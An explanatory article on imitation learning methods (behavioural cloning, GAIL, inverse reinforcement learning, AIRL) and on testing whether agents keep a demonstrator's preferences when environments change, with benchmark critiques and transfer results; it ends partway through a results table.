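# Testing whether imitation learning agents keep to a demonstrator's preferences when the situation changes

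## What demonstrations do and do not tell an agent

Imitation learning trains a robot or a software agent from recorded examples of someone doing the task. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a developer defines a numerical reward for each step and the agent finds by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest total. The reward is often hard to write. Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that showing a robot how to grasp something can be simple even when designing a reward that produces the same grasp is not. Developers have trained self-driving cars, helicopters, robot arms and game players from demonstrations.

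A demonstration gives an agent less information than a reward does, because it shows only what somebody did in one place on one occasion, whereas a reward specifies, at least roughly, what the developer wants. The recordings alone don't show whether an agent trained on them will keep doing what the demonstrator wanted when the place changes.

### States, policies and trajectories

Researchers usually model such tasks as Markov decision processes. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) defines such a process as having five parts. For a kitchen robot, the states are the possible arrangements of the room and the robot's joints, and the actions are the motor commands it can issue. The transition function gives the state that follows when the robot takes a given action in a given state. The reward function assigns a number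 to that step, and the discount factor sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A robot that runs a policy produces a trajectory, an ordered list of the states it passed through and the actions it took in them. A demonstration is a trajectory that the demonstrator produced. The imitating agent receives a set of demonstrations but no rewards.

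### Three ways to learn from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning (BC) treats the recordings as a pile of separate examples, each pairing a state $s$ with the action $a$ that the demonstrator took there, and trains a network to predict the action from the state. In the version that Toyer, Shah and colleagues describe in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020), the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives every action a probability, and training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the log loss over the data set $\mathcal{D}$:

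$$\mathcal{L}_{bc}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)]$$

When behavioral cloning (BC) trains a policy, an example has a loss of about 0.11 if the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. BC averages the loss over demonstrated states only, so the loss doesn't directly constrain what the policy does in other states.

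Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), also outputs a policy, but it trains two networks in turn. The policy first acts in the environment and leaves some trajectories. A classifier then trains on state-action pairs from those runs and from the demonstrations, and learns to label which came from which. Reinforcement learning next shifts the policy towards pairs that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator, and the cycle starts again. The two networks pull one expression in opposite directions:

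$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_E}[\log(1-D(x))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

$x$ is a state-action pair, $D(x)$ is the classifier's estimate that the pair came from the imitator, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. $H(\pi)$ measures the randomness of the imitator's policy, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly that randomness is rewarded. (Most modern code swaps the labels and gives the demonstrator the high values, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025).) Because GAIL trains the policy by running it in the environment, it can match the whole distribution of states and actions that the demonstrator visits, whereas BC fits one decision at a time. Once the two distributions match, the best classifier outputs one half for every pair, so the classifier at the end of training is a poor description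 of what the demonstrator wanted.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to describe the demonstrator's preferences by finding a reward function under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. To get behaviour, the developer then has to run reinforcement learning on that reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known application in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

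The problem with IRL is that many rewards fit the same recordings. One is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrator's. The version of IRL that Ho and Ermon start from rules this out by looking for a function under which the demonstrator's policy scores well and all other policies score badly. Many candidates still remain, and there is a proof that behaviour in a single environment cannot in general determine the reward.

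### Behaviour and preferences

The demonstrator's preferences are what the demonstrator wants to be true of the outcome, or of the way of reaching it. Toyer and colleagues call this the demonstrator's "intent". The demonstrated behaviour is the record of states and actions. In one of Toyer and colleagues' examples, a robot's owner deliberately washes a purple cravat separately from some white breeches. A recording would show two loads of laundry, but not that the owner separated them on purpose.

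A smaller household case makes the gap easier to inspect. Suppose a kitchen has two open shelves, with blue cups on the lower one and white cups on the upper. The owner takes the robot's controls and puts away a cup, ten times over. Each time the cup is blue, it starts from the same spot beside the sink, and it ends up on the lower shelf. At least three rules fit all ten recordings:

- **Colour:** put the cup with the others of its colour.
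- **Shelf:** put the cup on the lower shelf, whatever its colour.
- **Movement:** repeat the recorded arm movement, whatever is on the counter.

An owner might have the colour rule in mind because they like the shelves sorted, or the shelf rule because they have a small child who can reach only the lower shelf. Hardly anyone would want the movement rule for its own sake, though it may well be the easiest of the three to learn from ten near-identical recordings.

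None of the three methods can choose between the rules from these recordings. Policies that follow different rules give the same probabilities to the same actions in every demonstrated state, so they have the same BC loss. They also produce the same state-action pairs in this kitchen, so GAIL's classifier cannot tell them apart. An IRL algorithm can explain the recordings with a reward for matching colours, for cups on the lower shelf, or for each successive step of the arm movement. Adding a thousand recordings of the same kind would not change this. If a trained network does settle on one rule, the cause is its architecture and training procedure rather than the data.

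What separates the rules is a change in the kitchen, and only some changes do it.

| Change to the kitchen | Colour rule | Shelf rule | Movement rule | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lower shelf | Lower shelf | Lower shelf | Nothing |
| New paint on the wall | Lower shelf | Lower shelf | Lower shelf | Nothing |
| The cup is white | Upper shelf | Lower shelf | Lower shelf | Colour from the rest |
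| The stacks have swapped shelves | Upper shelf | Lower shelf | Lower shelf | Colour from the rest |
| The blue cup starts 20 cm to the left | Lower shelf | Lower shelf | Gripper closes on air | Movement from the rest |
| A white cup starts 20 cm to the left | Upper shelf | Lower shelf | Gripper closes on air | All three |

If the gripper misses the cup in the last row's test, the evaluator doesn't find out where the robot would have put it. This is a drawback of what otherwise looks like the most efficient test. A robot that smoothly carries the white cup to the wrong shelf has a goal failure, because it acted competently towards the wrong end. If it never gets hold of the cup, that is a skill failure, which supports a different conclusion about what the robot learned.

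The table also does not show which column is correct. That depends on the owner, and the evaluator has to learn it from a source other than the recordings.

### Drift from the agent's own errors

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those an agent meets at test time. The changed kitchens are one source of it. Much of the theory of imitation learning is about another source, the agent's own mistakes in an unchanged environment.

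Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car trained on human driving, with its own previous action among its inputs. People who are braking mostly go on braking, so the previous action predicts the next one almost perfectly. If the car brakes once by mistake at test time, that action becomes an input that predicts more braking, and the car drifts ever further from what a human driver would have done. Although the road is the same as before, the car's own error has led it into situations that the demonstrations hardly cover.

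Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator in a state that the demonstrator would visit, let $T$ be the number of steps in the task, and let $J$ be the total cost of a run, with the cost of each step between 0 and 1. Then

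$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound grows with $T^2$ because the first mistake can come at any step, and every step after it may go wrong as well. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, independent mistakes would add about 0.1 to the cost of a run, while the bound allows up to 10. Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, which lets the imitator act, asks the demonstrator which action they would choose in each state the imitator reached, adds those answers to the data and retrains. The extra cost then grows in proportion to $T$, provided the demonstrator could recover from any single mistake with little added cost.

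Researchers still don't know how much of this drift is unavoidable. Foster and colleagues showed that BC with the log loss need not get worse as tasks get longer, if the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of policies includes the demonstrator's and is not too complex. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game fit the theory. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reported a less encouraging result for robots in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They constructed control problems in which disturbances die out on their own, but any smooth, deterministic imitator still makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Committing to several actions at a time reduced these errors in their simulations, as did using diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise.

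Even if all of that work succeeded completely, the cups would still be a problem. A policy that follows any one of the three rules perfectly has $\epsilon = 0$, so the bound guarantees that it does at least as well as the owner under any cost function in the unchanged kitchen. That guarantee does not extend to a kitchen with white cups on the counter.

### Changes to ignore and changes to act on

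When the environment changes, an agent should sometimes carry on as before and sometimes act differently. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) calls a change "behavioral" if an expert policy would act differently because of it. Its running example is a robot told to put a carrot on a plate. A new table colour alters the camera image but not the expert's actions, so the robot should carry on. A heavier object that looks the same calls for a different grip, even though the image is unchanged. Moving the carrot changes both the image and the required actions.

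This distinction is useful, but it is based on actions, and preferences are mostly about outcomes. If a blue cup is moved 20 cm to the left, the robot needs a new arm movement but should still put the cup on the same shelf. If the cup is white instead and the owner sorts by colour, it belongs on a different shelf. Both changes are relevant in Gao and colleagues' sense. Moving the cup changes how the robot must do its job and mainly tests whether it still can, while changing the colour changes the outcome the owner wants and so tests whether the robot has learned the preference.

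For the owner with the small child, the white cup is a change to ignore. The same change matters to the other owner, so a robot that always uses the lower shelf is right in one house and wrong in the other. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, make the point with a robot that has handled ceramic and metal mugs and now has to fetch a glass one. If the user treats all mugs alike, the developer can teach the robot to disregard the material by editing the glass mug into old training images and keeping the old actions. If the user regards the glass object as a cup rather than a mug, the same training teaches the robot a mistake. Peng and colleagues argue that a designer cannot know beforehand which case holds, so they have the user give a demonstration after a failure and then say whether the changed feature matters.

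Engineers often use "robustness" to mean insensitivity to change, which is a poor stand-in for keeping to preferences. An agent should ignore new paint on the wall, but if its owner sorts items by colour, a test should catch the agent ignoring a change in the items' colour.

### Carrying a policy or a reward into the new setting

An evaluator can test what an agent has learned in a changed environment in two ways. In zero-shot transfer, the evaluator runs the trained policy there without further training. In reward transfer, the evaluator takes a reward learned in the old environment, usually by IRL, and uses it to train a new policy in the changed environment.

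Arora and Doshi, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, hold that a reward transfers to new situations better than a policy does, because even a slight change in how the environment responds to actions can make a learned policy unusable while the reward still applies. The cup example only partly supports this. With a longer arm, a reward for cups on the lower shelf would still apply, while a memorised sequence of joint movements would no longer work. But a reward for each step of the recorded movement also explains the ten recordings, and it would be as useless with the longer arm as the memorised sequence.

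## Why the usual benchmarks test only where the demonstrations were given

Researchers who publish imitation learning methods mostly run the trained agent in the environment where the demonstrator acted, from nearly the same starting positions, and add up the reward it earns. They mostly don't move the blue cup or swap it for a white one, though either change would help an evaluator work out what the robot had learned.

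### The standard protocol

Most of the tasks come from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Gym library packages them in a common format, and many of them run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. In one of the most popular, Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling over. A typical experiment on Hopper goes like this:

1. The researcher trains an expert by reinforcement learning on the task's own reward.
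2. The researcher records a few of the expert's runs and leaves the rewards out of the recordings.
3. The imitator trains on the recordings. (GAIL's practice runs take place on the same task.)
4. The researcher runs the imitator on that task for between 5 and 100 episodes. An episode is one run from start to finish, and each begins from a slightly different random pose.
5. The researcher adds up the task's reward over each episode, which gives the episode's return, and averages the returns.

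Many papers then rescale the average return $\bar{R}$ so that a policy acting at random scores 0 and the expert scores 1:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{\bar{R}(\pi) - \bar{R}(\pi_{\text{random}})}{\bar{R}(\pi_E) - \bar{R}(\pi_{\text{random}})}$$

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, worked this way with four expert runs per task, and averaged results over ten training runs with ten test episodes each. Like Ho and Ermon, they kept only one step in every 20 of each recording, because BC does about as well as GAIL with the full recordings. This made the benchmark harder without changing the task.

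The survey by Gavenski and colleagues covers 50 papers that propose new methods, and all of them follow some version of these training, running and averaging steps. The steps allow for a changed environment, but the choice of tasks mostly rules one out. The survey lists 66 environments, and six of them account for more than 80% of all uses: Hopper, two other simulated runners, a robot arm, and two small control problems called CartPole and MountainCar. Gavenski and colleagues class all of these except the robot arm as "validation" environments, which are good for checking that a method works at all and in which the start hardly varies. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, four numbers describe the start, and each lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Papers rarely report how they chose the random seeds that fix the starts, and some use the same seed for the expert and the imitator.

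The practice continues beyond these small tasks. Large robot models now score highly on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, but they are tested in much the same conditions as the demonstrations.

### Why researchers settled on it

The protocol has advantages. The tasks are free and ready to use, and each comes with a reward function. The expert was usually trained on that same reward, so the evaluator knows exactly what it was trained to optimize, which is seldom true of recordings of people. The expert's return also gives every new method a clear target.

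Testing in the environment that produced the demonstrations is also a fair check of the theory, because Ross and colleagues' bound and GAIL's distribution matching both concern that environment.

Habit is probably another reason. Researchers in supervised learning hold back a test set, but those in reinforcement learning usually train and score an agent in the same simulator, and imitation researchers adopted that practice along with the tasks. Gavenski and colleagues point out that a reinforcement learner has explored many states away from the best route, while an imitator is trained only on the states in its recordings. An imitator also has to infer the goal, and a test in the original setting barely checks whether it inferred the right one.

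### The case against it

A test can tell two rules apart only if they score differently on at least one part of it, as in the cups example. The critics claim that this almost never happens in the popular benchmarks.

One reason is that, as Toyer and colleagues observe, most of Gym's MuJoCo tasks have the same goal of running forward. When a demonstrator wants only that, an imitator has very little to misunderstand.

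The other reason is where test episodes start. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) generated 100,000 new starting states for each of five common tasks and measured their distance from the training data. The average gap per state variable was about 0.001 in MountainCar and 0.01 in CartPole, but 0.22 in Hopper and 0.74 in HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. They consider most of these starting states very similar to the training data. The larger figures are hard to judge without knowing each variable's range, so the paper's replay experiments are better evidence.

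In MountainCar, a car at the bottom of a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb out, and it loses a point for every step. Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded one expert episode with a return of −106.45. They then replayed the same actions in 100 new episodes, ignoring the car's state, and got an average of −104.87, which is better than the −110 needed for the task to count as solved. For Hopper, they found the recorded state closest to the current one at every step and copied the expert's action. This method scored 3530, compared with 3536 for the expert.

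The lookup responds to the robot's state, so it is more than a memorised movement. It has no grasp of the goal, yet it comes within 0.2% of the expert. The copied actions did make the robot hop forward, which is all the demonstrator wanted, and the score accurately measures hopping in this one setting. However, it can't support any claim about what the agent would do in a different setting.

Gavenski and Rodrigues built an alternative called Labyrinth, in which the agent sees a whole maze from above and has to walk to a marked tile. They trained six methods on 100 small mazes and tested them on mazes with different walls, keeping the start and the goal in the same two corners. BC solved 37% of the training mazes and 2% of the test mazes, GAIL solved 61% and 3%, and no method solved more than 5% of the test mazes. Undertraining explains part of these low scores, since BC with a stronger image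 network solved every training maze and 53% of the test mazes.

A gap of 47 points remains, though it may have nothing to do with preferences. The goal never moves in this experiment, and an agent that gets stuck among unfamiliar walls lacks skill at navigating. Another Labyrinth setting comes closer to testing preferences. It has two routes to the goal, one with ice that breaks underfoot, and the evaluator can move the ice to the other route without changing anything else. An agent that memorised the safe path would then walk onto the ice, whereas one that had learned to avoid ice would switch routes.

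### When staying alive looks like learning

Some of the return on these tasks owes nothing to the demonstrations at all. An episode of Hopper ends when the robot falls, and after that the robot collects no more reward, which for the learning algorithm is the same as a reward of zero from then on. In GAIL the reward before that point comes from the classifier. Suppose the labels are the modern way round, so that $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator. A common choice of reward is then

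$$r(s,a) = -\log(1 - D(s,a))$$

This reward is never negative, because $D$ lies between 0 and 1. A robot that stays up therefore collects more reward than one that falls, however good or bad the classifier is. If $D$ is stuck at 0.5, each step adds about 0.69. A robot that lasts 1,000 steps collects about 690, and one that falls after 50 collects about 35.

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the classifier's output at 0.5 for every step, used no demonstrations, and trained a policy on the resulting constant reward. The policy reached a return of about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's. It also beat BC, but BC was trained on the thinned recordings, which made it easier to beat. Hopper's own reward includes a point for every step the robot stays upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot could earn about as much by standing still.

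Toyer and colleagues describe ending an episode when the agent fails as "leaking" information about the goal. Hopper's designers considered falling bad, so they made the episode end when the agent falls. The agent gets that preference from the simulator's stopping rule, but an evaluator who sees only the return may think it came from the demonstrations.

The same bias does harm when the demonstrator wants to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert steps from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. An imitator could instead step back from 2 to 1 once before finishing, and so collect the reward for the first step twice. The backward step earns next to nothing, since the expert never takes it. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the detour is worse than the direct route only if

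$$r_{1\to 2} < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\; r_{2\to \text{goal}}$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, the first reward would have to be below about 2% of the second for the detour to yield less return. For an imitator that makes the detour, the best possible classifier gives the two steps probabilities of 1/2 and 2/3, which puts the first reward at about 63% of the second, far above that threshold. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible, an agent with this reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

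Another common reward, $\log D$, has the opposite fault. It is never positive, so an agent does best by ending the episode as soon as it can. Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, so that the classifier can estimate whether the demonstrator would have wanted to be there. Toyer and colleagues avoid the problem in MAGICAL by giving every episode of a task the same fixed length.

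### DERAIL's diagnostic tasks

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests for this flaw. It is a set of very small tasks, each meant to isolate one way an algorithm that learns from people can go wrong. In two of the tasks, the agent can either move between two states for ten steps or leave early. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should stay in the first and leave in the second.

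Freire and colleagues tested three public implementations of the same algorithm, GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. A good return on a task that can end early may therefore only reflect a bias in the implementation that happened to suit the task.

Most of the suite still keeps the demonstration setting:

| Task | What the agent has to do | What differs between demonstration and test |
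|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Take a safe route instead of a gamble | Nothing |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Stay, or leave early | Nothing |
| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row | Nothing |
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a grid and ignore 20 irrelevant numbers | Fresh random noise |
| Parabola | Trace a curve | A new random curve |
| LargestSum | Pick the half of a list with the larger sum | New random numbers |
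| ProcGoal | Walk to a goal on a large grid | New random positions |
| Sort | Put four numbers in order | New random numbers |
| InitShift | Choose turns in a branching tree | The agent starts in a branch the expert never entered |

The tasks with new curves, numbers or positions are stricter than Hopper, because a replayed movement would fail on them. BC matched the expert on LargestSum and ProcGoal but did little better than random on Parabola and Sort. However, the test cases still come from the same distribution as the demonstrations, so anything that was constant in the recordings, like the colour of the ten blue cups, stays constant in the test.

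Only InitShift tests the agent where no demonstrations were given. The expert starts at the root of the tree and turns right twice to reach the best leaf, worth +2. The agent starts one level down on the left, where a left turn leads to +1 and a right turn to −1. Every method that learned from demonstrations failed. Those that attach rewards to actions did worse than random, because the expert only turned right and they learned that turning right is good. The only method that succeeded learned from comparisons between pairs of runs, including runs through the left branch.

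A person who watched the expert would not know which way to turn on the left either, so this failure should not count against the algorithms. InitShift shows that recordings can lack the necessary information, which is a different problem from an agent ignoring information the recordings contain.

### What imitation learning promises

One could object that this criticism faults imitation learning for failing at a problem it was not designed to solve. A reviewer of Toyer and colleagues' MAGICAL paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, argued that standard imitation learning assumes the agent will face exactly the same dynamics as the demonstrator, so "of course" GAIL and BC fail when the evaluator changes them. The reviewer agreed that robustness is essential in practice, and objected mainly to the draft's use of "imitation learning" for a harder problem.

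Toyer and colleagues accepted the correction, and the published version of their paper uses the term "robust imitation" for the harder problem, in which an agent sees a few demonstrations in one setting and must follow the demonstrator's intent in other settings.

The reviewer is right about the theory, and a low score in a changed environment refutes no theorem about GAIL. But researchers often claim more than the theorems prove. Gavenski and Rodrigues complain that most imitation papers use the standard benchmarks to show that a model has learned the underlying task. In their survey, Gavenski and colleagues also take the wider view that the field's purpose is for an imitator to learn to accomplish the task and to work out how the teacher would act in states the recordings don't contain.

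One example is a small grid with eleven demonstrated routes to a goal. An agent that takes the action demonstrated most often in each square circles forever from half of the starting squares, because it keeps switching between routes and never completes one. It fails even though the grid is the same one used in the demonstrations.

The right test depends on the claim. The standard protocol is enough for a researcher who claims only to have matched an expert's return on Hopper. A claim that the agent learned the expert's preferences needs to be tested in a setting where an agent that hadn't learned them would behave differently.

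Another NeurIPS reviewer suggested creating such settings by modifying Gym, for instance with an add-on that changes colours, instead of building a new benchmark. This would take less work and keep results comparable. The difficulty is again the demonstrator's goal. If it is only to run forward, a new colour can show whether the agent is distracted, but few changes to the task would reveal a misunderstood preference.

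### Driving and gridworlds

Testing imitators in a changed setting predates MAGICAL. It has been normal in driving research since at least 2017, when Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues released *CARLA*, an open-source city driving simulator with two towns. They trained an imitator on about 14 hours of human driving in Town 1 and tested it in both towns. They also tested it in two kinds of weather it had never seen, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) also reserves Town 2 for testing, and *CIRL* (2018) adds four more kinds of unseen weather.

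These changes of setting mostly test skill. They are real changes, since a memorised sequence of steering movements would be useless in Town 2, but the imitator doesn't have to infer where the driver wanted to go. The drivers pressed buttons to record their intended turns, and a route planner issues the same commands at test time ("turn left at the next intersection"). The imitator has to ignore the new weather and steer differently on the new streets, but towards a goal it has already been given.

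No command tells the car to keep off the pavement or avoid pedestrians, so the imitator has to learn these preferences of the drivers from the recordings. CARLA can log collisions and departures from the lane, but in their navigation tests Dosovitskiy and colleagues counted a trip as a success if the car reached its destination in time, and they allowed it to ignore speed limits and traffic lights.

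The other exceptions come from IRL. Gleave and Habryka (2018) and Xu and colleagues (2019) used gridworlds, in which an agent moves between squares on a board, to study agents that learn from demonstrations of many related tasks so that they need fewer for the next one. According to Toyer and colleagues, both sets of experiments separate the environment in which the agent sees a demonstration from the one in which it has to act, as MAGICAL does. The agent has to infer the goal, so these experiments are closer to tests of preferences than CARLA is. But their tasks are simpler than MAGICAL's, and the benchmarks weren't built to change one aspect of the world at a time, so it is harder to tell from a bad result what the agent misunderstood. Other IRL researchers kept the familiar Gym tasks and changed the agent's body or surroundings, most famously by disabling two legs of a simulated ant.

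## Testing a learned reward on a changed body and a changed maze

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced the ant test and a new IRL method, AIRL, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to test whether a reward learned from demonstrations stays useful when the dynamics change, so that the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. They also built a simpler test, in which a point must get through a maze after the researchers move a wall. Other IRL researchers copied both tests, and versions of them still appear in results from 2025 and 2026.

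### How the test works

The ant is a simulated four-legged robot that has to run forward. The test has five steps:

1. The researchers train an expert on the task's true reward, with all four legs working, and record its runs.
2. AIRL learns a reward from the recordings. It can practise with the intact ant, but it never receives the true reward.
3. The researchers freeze the learned reward, so it stays the same from here on.
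4. They disable and shrink the two front legs and train a new policy on this body. The frozen reward is the policy's only feedback, and there are no demonstrations of the disabled ant.
5. They score the new policy with the true reward.

The maze test follows the same steps. In the demonstrations, the point passes to the left of the wall to reach its target. The researchers then move the wall so that the point has to pass to the right of it.

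Fu and colleagues compare AIRL's results with two others. The first is from a policy trained on the true reward in the changed environment, which is roughly the best that any learned reward could achieve. The second is from a GAIL policy trained in the original environment and run in the changed one without further training (zero-shot transfer).

### Why AIRL's reward depends only on the state

Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, and some of them stop working when the dynamics change. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that one can add a certain kind of term to a reward $r$ without changing which policy is best:

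$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each state a number. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state with a high $\Phi$ and loses it on leaving, so over a long run the bonuses cancel out, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state. Researchers call this reward shaping. An IRL algorithm can't distinguish $r$ from $\hat{r}$, because the same demonstrations are optimal under both.

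A shaping bonus in the learned reward does no harm in the old environment, but it can cause problems in a changed one if the algorithm learns a reward for state-action pairs. Such a reward does not take the next state as an input, so any shaping bonus in it depends on where each action led under the old dynamics.

Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states. From the start, action $a$ leads to state A and action $b$ to state B, and the agent then returns to the start. Leaving A earns a point and leaving B loses one, so the expert always chooses $a$. A reward of +1 for choosing $a$ and −1 for choosing $b$ explains this behaviour equally well. But if the destinations are swapped, so that $a$ leads to B, an agent trained on the reward for actions still chooses $a$ and loses a point on every round trip. Some methods made a similar mistake on DERAIL's InitShift task, learning that turning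 right is good.

AIRL avoids this by making the state the reward's only input. Its classifier has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

$D$ is the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator, and $\pi$ is the current policy. The function $g$ is the reward that the researchers will take to the new environment, while $h$ is there to absorb any shaping, and they leave it behind. Fu and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, provided that the true reward depends only on the state, that each action has a certain outcome, and that the states are sufficiently connected. (The constant is harmless only if the agent can't change the length of an episode. Otherwise it can act like the survival bonus that GAIL's reward gave on Hopper.)

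### Results on the ant and the maze

Fu and colleagues report these averages over five runs. Higher is better in both columns.

| What the researchers carried over | Practice in the new setting | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL policy | No | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| AIRL reward for states and actions | Yes | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward for states only | Yes | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| True reward | Yes | −8.5 | 315.5 |

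In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. With this reward, the disabled ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the intact ant runs sideways. This gait earned 41% of what the true reward achieved. The GAIL policy was close to optimal on the intact ant but didn't move the disabled one forward. In the maze, the GAIL policy and the state-action reward both led the point towards the old route, which the wall now blocked.

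Practice alone can't explain AIRL's success, because agents trained on the state-action reward had the same opportunity to practise and still failed.

Fu and colleagues also ran the usual benchmark, with 50 demonstrations and no change of body. GAIL scored 1359 on the ant, AIRL with a state-action reward 1239, and AIRL with a state-only reward 1089. On the disabled ant the order was reversed, so a researcher who chose a method by its benchmark return would have chosen the one that did worst on the new body. The comparison isn't quite fair to GAIL, whose policy wasn't trained on the new body, but both versions of AIRL were trained there and their order reversed too.

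### Repeats by other researchers

In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) objected that a state-only reward is too limited for most practical tasks. For example, rewards for walking robots usually penalize large motor forces, which depend on the action. Their method, EAIRL, learns a reward for state-action pairs. To stop the reward from fitting the demonstrations too narrowly, they also train the policy to seek "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens next.

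They repeated the test with the ant's front legs disabled. EAIRL's reward led to a score of 348, compared with 176 for AIRL's state-only reward, 46 for its state-action reward and 433 for the true reward. In the maze, the scores were −7.0 for EAIRL's reward, −8.1 for AIRL's state-only reward and −5.0 for the true reward. They didn't test a directly transferred policy, so the learned rewards can't be compared with that approach.

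With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant again reached 41% of the true-reward score. Qureshi and colleagues think the score is low because the learned reward has no penalty for effort, so the ant moves aggressively and sometimes flips over after a few steps. If they are right, the ant test involves two preferences, moving forward and not straining the motors, and AIRL learned only the first. The total score can't show this because it adds progress and penalties together.

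Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021) did compare their method, *OPIRL*, with transferred policies, which came from two imitation methods, OPOLO and Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC, by Kostrikov and colleagues). OPIRL is similar to AIRL but reuses stored experience, so it needs less practice. The tests were a maze with a moved barrier, an ant with two shortened front legs, and an ant with all its legs doubled in length.

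Both transferred policies failed on all three tests. On the short-legged ant, DAC scored −39 and OPOLO −47, while a new policy trained on OPIRL's reward scored 622 and one trained on the true reward scored 730. In the maze, OPIRL scored −14, compared with −32 for DAC and −8 for the true reward. Hoshino and colleagues describe OPIRL's ant results as near-optimal, but this overstates its performance on the long-legged ant, where it averaged 2024, or 37% of the true-reward score, with a spread of ±1435.

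AIRL also failed all three tasks, and its score of −44 in the maze is far below what the two earlier papers reported. But in the same paper it had already failed on an ordinary ant, even with 16 demonstrations, and Hoshino and colleagues blame the limit of a million practice steps. Since the reward never worked on the original body, its failure on a changed one is not evidence about transfer.

Hoshino and colleagues say the transferred policies failed because they had overfitted to the old environment and hadn't learned the underlying goal. The ant results can't support the claim about the goal, because an ant that lacks the skill to walk on its new legs would fail in much the same way whether its policy had learned to go forward or only to repeat a gait.

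### What practice in the new setting adds

Transferring the learned reward avoids some of this difficulty, because a new policy can learn the missing skill through practice. If the agent then moves competently but in the wrong direction, the reward is probably the cause.

The drawback is that a good result no longer shows how an agent would behave when it first enters the changed environment. It shows that a developer who has the frozen reward, access to that environment and time to train there can get the behaviour the demonstrator wanted. Suppose the owner of the cups buys a robot with a longer arm. By training on a reward for cups on the lower shelf, the robot might eventually learn to put them away, but only after dropping a great many, which would matter in the owner's kitchen though not in a simulator.

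In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the practice contributes. The method of the same name trains a policy on the current reward, checks how closely the policy's actions match the demonstrator's, and adjusts the reward to improve the match. They call carrying over a reward without new demonstrations "zero-shot", even though a new policy then trains on it. In their main task, a robot arm must bring its gripper within 10 cm of a target whose position changes each episode. The targets in the 100 demonstrations all lie in a cube with 20 cm sides, and the test targets come from larger cubes. The table gives success rates.

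| Side of the test cube | BC-IRL reward, new policy | BC-IRL policy | AIRL reward, new policy | AIRL policy | BC policy | GAIL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 94% | 96% | 89% | 86% | 88% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 70% | 94% | 57% | 56% | 58% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 48% | 34% | 38% | 35% | 37% |

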